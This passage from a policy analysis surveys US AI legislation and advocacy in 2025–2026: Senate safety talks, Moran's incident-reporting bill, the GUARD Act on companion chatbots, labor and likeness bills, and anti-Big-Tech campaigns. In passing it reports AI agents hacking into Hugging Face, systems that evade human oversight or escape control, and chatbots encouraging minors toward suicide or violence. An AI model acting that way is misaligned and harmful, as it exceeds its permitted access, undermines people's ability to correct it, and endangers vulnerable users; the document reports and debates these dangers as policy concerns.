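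| Who | Date | Dangers named | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on its renaming | June 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | No |
| Trump's order on model reviews, as Bullock describes it | June 2026 | Offensive cyber abilities | No |
| Cruz, on the Senate draft | September 2026 | Biological and nuclear threats | No |
| Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat | September 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons | No |
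| ARI and allies, to Senate leaders | September 2026 | Catastrophic and existential risks, including models that escape oversight | Yes |

Cruz mentioned neither AI agents hacking other companies nor systems acting outside human control, the two dangers that had alarmed Congress that month. His wording suggests someone misusing a model to build a weapon. A developer could prevent that by making the model refuse such requests but still have no reliable way to control the model.

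If the final bill had used Cruz's list, developers would have had no new duty to prevent an escape or a cyberattack. But if the same list had also set the limits of preemption, states could have continued to regulate those dangers. A broader list would then have strengthened the federal duty and displaced more state law. The aides spoke of "catastrophic risks" in general, so Cruz may simply have picked the examples that Republicans would find easiest to accept.

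The talks ran into trouble almost at once. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that negotiators disagreed about how far to go and that Cantwell, who wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models, had taken her concerns to X. On September 14 Thune told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Trump said existing authorities were enough.

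Trump's answer exposed a weakness in the security argument. His administration had already used export controls to take a dangerous model off the market, so he could reasonably ask why he needed a new law. Bullock argues that the same episode shows why one is needed, because the government was caught by surprise and relied on powers that Congress had designed for other purposes, with doubtful legality and no due process for the company.

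Two days after Trump's remarks, ARI and its allies sent their letter, which set minimum terms for any Senate bill: binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no preemption of stronger state laws. The draft's preemption clause may have conflicted with the last term. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated and that the committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl News, later reported in a headline that the three senators had come close to proposing a bill before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

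On December 4, Hashim and colleagues listed three serious frontier bills before Congress, none of which preempts stronger state laws. The list did not include the senators' draft. Cantwell was in line to succeed Cruz as committee chair in January, and in the framework she had published in October, she called for "constant oversight" of frontier models and did not discuss preemption. The president's position may matter more than hers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto and argues that this favors light regulation.

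### Nathaniel Moran's version

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican whom Trump has endorsed, makes a security argument that includes loss of control. His office's June 2026 press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, warns of systems that can modify their own behavior, evade human oversight and speed up their own development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban similar traits. Moran complains that the government has no clear way to find out when something goes wrong.

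Moran's bill would give a developer seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a dangerous incident and, in the most serious cases, give the department 48 hours to inform Congress, according to PYMNTS. Moran called it an early-warning mechanism. Because the bill requires only reporting, a conservative can support it without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

About a month after Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI helped his case by revealing that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, writes that no other bill would have forced the company to disclose the attack. In July Moran also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act for leading developers, and he backs three bills on export controls. Together these proposals would restrain American companies slightly and foreign rivals much more.

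Moran has limited power to advance them. He serves on the House's China committee, which cannot send bills to the floor, and is not on any committee that handles major AI legislation. Irwin reports that most Republican politicians avoid discussing the risks of an industry so close to Trump. Lobbyists say Moran is quietly moving colleagues toward a stronger position. He rejects this and says lawmakers make up their own minds. In October he was considering a proposal from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and planned to hire a staff member to work only on AI.

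### Does talk of a race defeat restraint?

Some critics think that advocates who promise to help America beat China are strengthening the best argument against regulation. Once a legislator accepts that the country must finish first, opponents can object to any rule on the grounds that it would cause delay. Cruz has argued this way for years. His committee's fact sheet on the 2025 moratorium had "Beating China in the AI Race" in its title, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. In the week he was negotiating the Senate draft, he told Politico that he would rather have "American killer robots" than Chinese ones. Nellis (2026) titled a reply *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. Later in the month of Cruz's remark, Representative Jodey Arrington, another Texas Republican, used the need to beat China to argue for erring on the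 side of innovation. A former chief executive of the job site Indeed called that argument false, according to *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026).

Advocates could refuse to talk about a race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that the story of a race between the United States and China is false and serves to justify weaker oversight. Most advocates in Washington have instead accepted the goal of winning the race and argued that rules help achieve it. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter saying that clear, trusted rules "unlock innovation" by giving people confidence. This is plausible over the long run, but AI companies have found plenty of customers without such rules. Anthropic's annualized revenue reportedly tripled to $3 billion in five months of 2025.

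Obsolete offers better evidence by noting that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has still cut the American lead from years to months. Its example is rather weak, though. Chinese chatbots disabled image recognition during national college entrance exams, which shows that a country can restrict AI products and keep advancing, but gives little indication of how much testing or delaying a frontier model would slow its progress.

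Thune replied that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting America's ability to stay ahead. His argument is convincing for incident reports and protection against theft, which take developers little time. It is less convincing for a long review before release, and it fails for a pause, which is meant to delay development. Export controls like those Moran supports could reduce the ground America would lose by slowing China as well, but they would make it harder to get China to agree to a joint halt. Sanders and Steve Bannon also disagree about China, although both want to restrain the AI companies.

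Justin Curl, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested in October that the Chinese government worries less about AI safety because it has stronger means of control. If he is right, a treaty would be hard to reach even if American advocates stopped talking about a race. OpenAI said in September that it would work toward global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

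## Arguing from harm to children

Advocates who argue from harm to children mainly target companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, a lover or a fictional character and can keep a teenager talking for months. They usually ask legislators to ban use by minors, require age checks or parental controls, or create a right to sue. Legislators in both parties are unusually willing to support these measures.

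### Why it crosses party lines

Senator Josh Hawley's office drafted a bill on companion chatbots. A source familiar with the plan told Axios that the office thought policies focused on harm to children could "go the distance" (*Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*, 2025).

The argument starts with a specific victim. Sewell Setzer III was a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. Skeptics can't deny that he died, even if they dispute the cause.

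His mother, Megan Garcia, is also hard to discredit as an advocate. She needs no technical training to describe what happened to her son, and opponents can't credibly accuse her of hyping AI for investors.

Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing as the legal theories available against chatbot companies. Courts have applied these theories to other products for decades, so a conservative who dislikes new regulators can still support a family's right to sue.

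Legislators take little political risk by supporting such a bill. Melania Trump has taken up children's online safety, which makes it easier for a Republican to vote for a chatbot bill without seeming to break with the president on AI. A legislator who votes against one may have to explain the vote to parents in the room.

### From Garcia's lawsuit to the GUARD Act

In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, for wrongful death. According to WIND's *Parents of teens who died by suicide after AI chatbot interactions testify*, she argued that highly sexualized conversations with the chatbot had increasingly isolated her son from real life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*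 (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI were also settling with several other families. Because a settlement sets no precedent, the suit left the law largely unchanged.

Garcia had more effect in Congress. On September 16, 2025, she testified before Hawley's Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* lists two other parents among the witnesses, including Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son had died after using ChatGPT. AI companies declined to appear, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*, which quotes Garcia on their motives: "The goal was never safety. It was to win a race for profit." A year later, Jacob Coxon complained about the same race but feared a different harm.

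Hawley had a draft within a month and introduced the GUARD Act on October 28. Garcia and other parents joined him at the announcement. The lead Democrat is Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. U.S. Senate records show 13 Democratic sponsors, including Chris Murphy, and 7 Republican sponsors, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee.

The text that Hawley took to the committee, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, has five main parts:

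- **Companions.** A company must verify the age of everyone who uses an AI companion, freeze existing accounts until it has done so, and shut out anyone under 18.
- **Disclosure.** Every chatbot must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human. It must also disclose that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.
- **Crimes.** A company may not offer a chatbot if it knows, or recklessly ignores, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or solicits them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The fine is up to $250,000 per offense.
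- **Enforcement.** The US attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and state attorneys general can ask a court to stop violations.
- **State laws.** States keep any chatbot law that protects users at least as well.

The ban may reach further than its sponsors suggest. Its definition of a companion includes chatbots that simulate emotional interaction and take part in exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant could fit this definition if a teenager used it for homework and then confided in it, so a cautious company might check every user's age. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups found the language too broad. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, expects the courts to strike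 the ban down as a limit on speech. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) also criticizes the bill for not letting parents consent on a child's behalf.

The committee still approved the bill unanimously on April 30, with parents watching, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The vote was 22 to 0, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. He then demanded that Majority Leader John Thune hold an immediate floor vote and threatened to force one. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on May 11, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse in January if it does not pass.

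Hawley's bill faced several rivals. A few days before the committee vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would have companies build "family accounts" through which parents control how their children use chatbots. OpenAI approved of it. Garcia, Raine and his wife Maria, and another mother, Mandi Furniss, did not want it to displace Hawley's bill. They and hundreds of others signed a letter criticizing proposals that place most of the burden on children and parents, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Two more bipartisan pairs of senators offered chatbot bills in June and July. Supporters of the competing bills agreed about the harm but disagreed about whether companies or parents should have to prevent it.

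The House and Senate had a similar disagreement. At the end of June the House passed a broader package on children's online safety by 267 to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care that senators considered essential. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

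By November, supporters of child-safety legislation hoped to pass it as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate's version includes a measure by Hawley and Richard Durbin that would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The measure is a separate bill from the GUARD Act.

### Whether these laws help with catastrophic risk

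Some advocates hope that rules protecting children from AI will lead to rules for frontier models. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* bases this argument mainly on testing. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, compares an AI model to a car seat, which a manufacturer has to test before anyone puts a child in it. A company that had to check its model for any possible harm would also be better prepared to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

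AB 1064, a 2025 California bill, would originally have required developers to submit their products to a safety audit. Legislators weakened the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it because he thought it might keep minors from using these products at all.

Liability is another possible link. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (March 2026) described a father's claim that Google's Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son killed himself. If courts decide what counts as a safe design in such cases, developers may apply the standard to everything they release. But a lawsuit requires an injured person and a defendant who can pay, so it is a poor remedy for a disaster that kills thousands of people or costs more than the company is worth.

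The hope for staff expertise assumes that offices learn about AI from chatbot cases and then use that knowledge elsewhere. Hawley and Blumenthal are not clear examples of this, because they were already working on frontier risk when they introduced their chatbot bill, the GUARD Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 they pressed for a vote on another of their bills, which would set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems. The Senate numbers bills in the order they arrive, so that bill (S. 2938) came before the GUARD Act (S. 3062).

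The opposing claim is that child safety takes up time Congress could spend on catastrophic risk and produces age checks that do nothing about dangerous capabilities. The claim about time is hard to prove. The House made time for child safety in June but not for frontier AI in September, but Speaker Johnson and President Trump opposed heavy regulation anyway, and more time would probably not have changed their minds. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer of a more specific worry, that separate laws for separate risks could become a patchwork. He would prefer one federal system of transparency and audits that includes rules for children.

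Two state laws from 2025, California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions, provide better evidence than predictions do. They were among the first of their kind, and neither does much of what optimists expect.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's AI companion law | GUARD Act (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day | Attorneys general can sue, and companies risk criminal fines |
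| Duty to test before release | None | None | None |
| Information for government staff | Yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027 | No regular reports | No regular reports |
| Age checks | None, but extra duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor | None; the rules cover users of all ages | Yes, for AI companions |
| Weapons, hacking or loss of control | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

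Both state laws require companies to keep a protocol for responding when a user talks about suicide. Preparing one probably involves some testing, but a company could comply without finding out whether its model can help design a virus. California's law also creates a new right to sue, which is the best evidence for the hopeful side, but it covers only violations of the chatbot rules. The reports California requires go to experts on suicide, who lack the expertise to assess a cyberattack.

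The critics are also only partly right, because neither state requires age checks. Their complaint applies much better to the GUARD Act. The federal bill also bars the attorney general from writing rules on AI development outside the bill's narrow subject, so a later administration could not use it to regulate frontier models. But its ban on reckless disregard gives companies a reason to test how their chatbots treat minors.

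A legislature can avoid the choice by putting both subjects in one bill. Illinois lawmakers were considering such a bill in May 2026, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act would make developers publish a child protection plan and face civil penalties for violations. The bill is close to Brundage's proposal, and a parent who testifies for it is asking for something in it.

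### How opponents use the frame

Advocates have cited harm to children to defend state AI laws in general, so supporters of preemption can respond by exempting the laws about children. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed on such an exemption during the 2025 moratorium fight. President Trump's December 2025 executive order also excluded child-safety laws from the preemption proposal he wanted his advisers to draft.

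An exemption for child safety laws can greatly weaken the argument from harm to children. In *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, an essay for Common Sense Media, teenage advocate Samara Gorton warned that companies could use the moratorium to challenge state protections as an undue burden. A carefully written exemption would remove that problem and cover most of her examples, which are about sexual images of minors and AI companions. It would not protect California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which address catastrophic risk, so a campaign that wants to save those laws has to explain separately why they matter.

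Companies can also support a child-safety law while trying to shape its details. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. One method is to limit duties to users the company knows are minors. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found such wording in a Hawaii bill, and some advocates fear that it lets a company ignore strong signs that a user is a child. California's SB 243 has a similar limit. A law could instead require companies to find out which users are minors, but that leads back to the age checks that privacy groups oppose.

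OpenAI has even campaigned with a child-safety group. Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on children and AI in 2025, and OpenAI filed a competing one. In January 2026 they merged the measures into one proposal with age checks and independent audits. The deal gave Common Sense a wealthy partner and spared it an expensive contest. It also gave OpenAI a say in the rules it would have to follow.

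The Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026 with a video of parents' testimony to Congress, is harder to classify. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*, a Fox News article (Macias, 2026), presents it as a challenge to the technology companies, whereas the Higher Ground Institute, which drew up the map of AI factions, describes it as a pro-AI group. Either description could fit the position of its chief executive, Janet Kelly, who wants AI with "American values, not just Silicon Valley values" and says that AI can be good for children if companies develop it responsibly.

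The alliance's policy council fits Fox's description better. Its chair is Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, and its members come from the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and other socially conservative groups. A fellow of the Institute for Family Studies had already criticized Big Tech's influence on Trump. The alliance expected to spend at least $10 million in 2026, but Macias names no donors, so industry money cannot be ruled out. A legislator could learn more by asking whether the alliance would accept a federal law that protects children and preempts state rules on frontier models.

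## Arguing from jobs, labor and creative work

Unions and artists' groups make three arguments about AI. The first is that it will put large numbers of people out of work. The second is that employers use it to monitor, discipline and replace workers without giving them a say. The third, made by performers and writers, is that companies copy their voices, faces and scripts without permission. Each argument leads to different bills and attracts different Republicans, though campaigners often treat all three as one subject, "AI and jobs".

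### Job losses across the economy

The best-known bipartisan bill on job losses would only collect information. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in November 2025. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant jobs they had decided not to fill. The department would decide which private companies must also report, and would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end.

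The Senate sent the bill to its labor committee, and neither chamber has passed it. A House version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed in June. James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced it with two Democrats, but as a delegate he cannot vote on final passage.

Like Nathaniel Moran's bill on AI incidents, the Warner-Hawley bill lets legislators act without agreeing on how bad things will get. Its sponsors don't seem to agree either. In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), Warner talks about finding new opportunities, while Hawley warns that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Hawley attributes the figure to unnamed experts, and it resembles a 2025 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Little evidence supports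 the forecast so far. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) noted in October 2026 that widespread unemployment caused by AI had not yet appeared.

Better data would help settle this, but companies may not supply it. The bill covers job losses "substantially due" to AI without defining the phrase, and it sets no penalty for a company that reports badly. A similar rule in New York has required employers since 2025 to disclose whether a mass layoff is related to AI. In the first year no notice cited AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts it recorded.

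Both numbers are uncertain. Employers may be more willing to attribute layoffs to AI when talking to investors than when reporting to a state agency. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI.

Most of the other proposals would help workers after AI has harmed them. The bills that GovAI reviewed focus on data and training. Google has endorsed several bipartisan workforce bills, which suggests that these bills would cost AI companies little. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has a bill that would instead tax the companies to fund training and a stronger safety net. The presidents of the Teamsters, whose members include many truck drivers, and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) endorsed it, according to *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work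 for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office.

Fewer Republicans sign on to bills that spend money. Senator Ron Wyden proposed up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits when the jobless rate reaches 8.5 percent, and the three co-sponsors Blake names are all Democrats.

### Control over AI at work

Unions more naturally turn to bargaining power as a remedy. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and others, argues that workers need a counterweight as employers adopt AI. The AFL-CIO is the country's largest federation of unions. The Writers Guild of America used that power in 2023, when it struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

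Unions have asked legislatures to make employers give notice of layoffs caused by AI and keep humans involved in decisions to discipline or fire workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From July 2027, employers in the state must tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, welcomed it as one of four new laws that would "ensure human control over this technology". A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed the federation's No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people.

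The Teamsters backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and argued that they would protect road safety as well as jobs. Governor Newsom vetoed both bills.

### Voices, faces and scripts

The artists' argument is modeled on a Tennessee law, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act (ELVIS Act), which has been in force since July 2024. State law already treated a person's name, photograph and likeness as property, and the act added the voice. A singer can sue anyone who publishes an imitation of their voice without permission or distributes software whose main purpose is to make such imitations.

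Both chambers of the Tennessee legislature passed the ELVIS Act unanimously. The Academy of Country Music supported it, as did SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers. Governor Bill Lee, a Republican, signed it in a honky-tonk with the country singer Luke Bryan beside him.

Property rights explain much of the appeal to conservatives. A Republican who dislikes regulating technology companies can still believe that a singer owns her voice, and in Tennessee the people making that argument also come from a large local industry. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried enough about the act to negotiate an exemption for artists from the moratorium on state AI laws.

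Blackburn and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, want a federal version, the NO FAKES Act. It would give everyone a right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorized ones (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Platforms would have to take down unlicensed copies (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The sponsors' May 2026 revision includes a new procedure for contesting removals and an exemption for libraries and archives (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*).

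Few AI bills have had support as broad as the NO FAKES Act. OpenAI, TikTok, Disney and the record companies endorsed it alongside SAG-AFTRA, and Representative Salazar's office also lists the AFL-CIO as a supporter. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the record industry's trade association, RIAA, counts the White House's AI framework as further support. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18.

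On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass her bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). To get around his objection, Senate leaders would have to give the bill floor time. They have not done that for her bill or for Hawley's chatbot bill.

The 2025 version would have preempted most future state laws on digital copies but left older ones, including Tennessee's, in place. SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, accepting a trade on digital copies that the AFL-CIO rejects for AI law in general.

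The bill does little for writers, whose usual complaint is that companies trained models on their work. The TRAIN Act, which Hawley and Blackburn co-sponsored with two Democrats in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records, but Congress hasn't passed it either.

### What they bring to a safety campaign

ControlAI's British campaign had about three full-time advisers. The AFL-CIO's unions, by contrast, have close to 15 million members, so almost every member of Congress has some as constituents. The unions also spend money on elections, have permanent lobbyists and know the committee staff. Artists are fewer but more visible. The country singer Martina McBride testified for the NO FAKES Act in May 2025, and more than 16,000 SAG-AFTRA members signed a letter supporting it in June 2026.

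Safety groups have started to work with both labor and creative groups. In spring 2026 ARI and Encode signed a letter to Congress with the AFL-CIO, the AFT, the Communications Workers of America and the Writers Guild of America West. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, joined later. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which the signers call for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" and never mention weapons or loss of control. The safety groups endorsed labor's agenda and in return gained allies against preemption.

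Labor organizations have also backed a statement from an AI safety group. The Future of Life Institute lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA among the supporters of its Pro-Human AI Declaration. One of the declaration's principles is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. That would help both an actor whose voice was stolen and an investigator looking into a laboratory accident. However, signing the declaration does not commit an organization to supporting any bill.

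In September 2024, SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures made the same request in an open letter. Newsom vetoed the bill that month, shortly after signing two bills on digital copies of performers that SAG-AFTRA also wanted. A governor can satisfy a campaign ally like SAG-AFTRA by signing the narrower bills it wants, even while vetoing the broader one.

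The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, has gone furthest, saying that warnings of rogue agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction" (VitalLaw, *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, September 24, 2026). Senator Kelly's office published her endorsement of his training bill the same day. She evidently saw no conflict between the two causes, but Kelly's bill would not make rogue agents less likely.

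### Which labor remedies also reduce catastrophic risk

| Measure | Example | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting workers who raise concerns about AI | A House draft of June 2026 | Useful, if it covers staff at frontier developers and dangers that break no existing law |
| Reporting job losses | Hawley-Warner bill | Small. It could show how fast AI is taking over work, including work at AI companies |
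| Requiring a human decision or operator | No Robo Bosses Act, the truck bills | Depends on the system. A driver can stop a truck, but a manager who approves firings has no power over a model |
| Bargaining rights | Union contracts | Little, unless employees of a frontier developer use them to refuse dangerous work |
| Retraining and unemployment benefits | Kelly and Wyden bills | None |
| Rights and royalties for artists | ELVIS Act, NO FAKES Act | Almost none |

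The Hawley-Warner bill is relevant to AI safety because of its clause on unfilled jobs. Many safety researchers worry about AI that speeds up its own development. If a publicly traded developer stopped replacing engineers because its models did their work, it would have to report those positions every quarter. The bill would also put the underlying data online. These reports would be a crude signal that AI was speeding up its own development, and a private developer would have to report only if the Labor Department included it.

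The ELVIS Act resembles AI safety legislation in one respect, since it makes a tool's maker liable based on the tool's purpose. But a plaintiff has to show that the tool's main purpose is unauthorized copying, so the rule doesn't cover general-purpose models, which are the ones that could help someone build a weapon.

"Human control" is the phrase most likely to mislead an ally. Gonzalez used it for workplace laws meant to ensure that a person makes the decision and answers for it. Safety researchers usually mean that people can still correct a model or shut it down. An AI company could leave its workplace decisions to people and still build a model that they can't correct or shut down.

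In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page federal draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier models with provisions on layoffs and the treatment of workers who raise concerns about AI, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes. Labor groups still opposed it, as did industry and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft would also have preempted state AI laws, which probably lost it more union support than the worker provisions gained.

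### Where unions and safety groups disagree

The sharpest conflict is over data centers. Senator Sanders and other advocates of slowing AI want to halt their construction, but electricians and carpenters earn a living building them. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March, and that building unions have led the fight against state moratoriums on data centers. An organizer for an electricians' local in Northern Virginia defended the centers in the New York Times in August. The president of the office workers' union, OPEIU, responded in the Guardian that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

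Weingarten appeared with Sanders when he unveiled his construction moratorium, but later said the AFT did not support one. Her union also trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety group that doesn't back a construction ban, such as ControlAI, avoids one disagreement with the building trades.

A less obvious problem is that AI is a low priority for unions. Gruenberg (2026) reports in *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* that the AFL-CIO's agenda begins with the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organize a union, and a higher minimum wage. Some labor advocates also distrust predictions of mass job loss. Mills Rodrigo describes mass unemployment as a favorite prediction of the industry's leaders, "alongside it curing cancer and killing us all". People who regard all three predictions as sales talk will be wary of a partner who believes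 the one about extinction.

Opposition to federal preemption has kept unions and safety groups allied so far, but a bill could divide them. If Congress preempted only state laws on frontier models, SB 951 and the other workplace laws would survive, and unions would have less reason to oppose the bill. If Congress instead offered strict federal safety standards in exchange for overriding state labor rules, some safety groups would be tempted to accept. ARI and its allies ruled out such a trade in their September letter to Senate leaders.

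## Arguing against the power of large technology companies

Some advocates think extinction risk, harm to children and lost jobs all result from a few very rich companies deciding how to build AI while everyone else lives with the consequences. They see AI safety as another fight against corporate power, like those that unions and the populist left have led for generations. They want laws that the companies cannot shape and politicians who do not depend on the companies' money.

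### Why profits would make the companies opponents

*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) made this case in November 2026 to readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger rules on AI.

The adviser argues that any law strong enough to reduce extinction risk, such as a pause in frontier development or a ban on superintelligence, will also cut the companies' profits. Because companies protect their profits, advocates should, in this view, expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to resist once "substantial checks on their power are on the table", and should learn from people who have fought large companies. The adviser also expects the struggle to last for decades, because the technology will keep advancing after the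 first law passes.

The claim about profits is convincing for a pause, which would stop a company from selling its next product, but weaker for cheaper measures. A rule against the theft of models protects a developer's profits as well as the public. A company might even accept an expensive law if its rivals had to obey it too. Such a law would remove the excuse Jacob Coxon described, that competitors will carry on regardless. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory federal requirements two months before the essay appeared, although that does not show how strict a law it would accept.

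The adviser counts other laws as part of the same fight, including laws about AI that denies people health benefits, replaces workers or enters schools. The adviser argues that these harms leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe. The laws would also cost the companies money, but a law can do that without making a developer's models safer. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about resilience, which is much harder to test than the claim about profits.

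### Demands on candidates

Tech workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with $5 million, against more than $100 million from Silicon Valley (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Because the group could not outspend its opponents, it set out to make their money embarrassing. Its *Who we are* promises to publish donor networks, name the politicians involved, support candidates who will pass safety rules, and organize workers and parents. Gage calls this approach "the punish lane" and also places Tomorrow Together in it, a group that a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead.

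An example of this tactic came on October 7, when Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter of demands and warned that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported the same morning that the similarly named super PAC Guardrails Alliance would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates. The advertisements gave politicians a reason to agree to the letter's demands. A candidate who agrees before an election has also made a public commitment that advocates can quote when a bill comes up.

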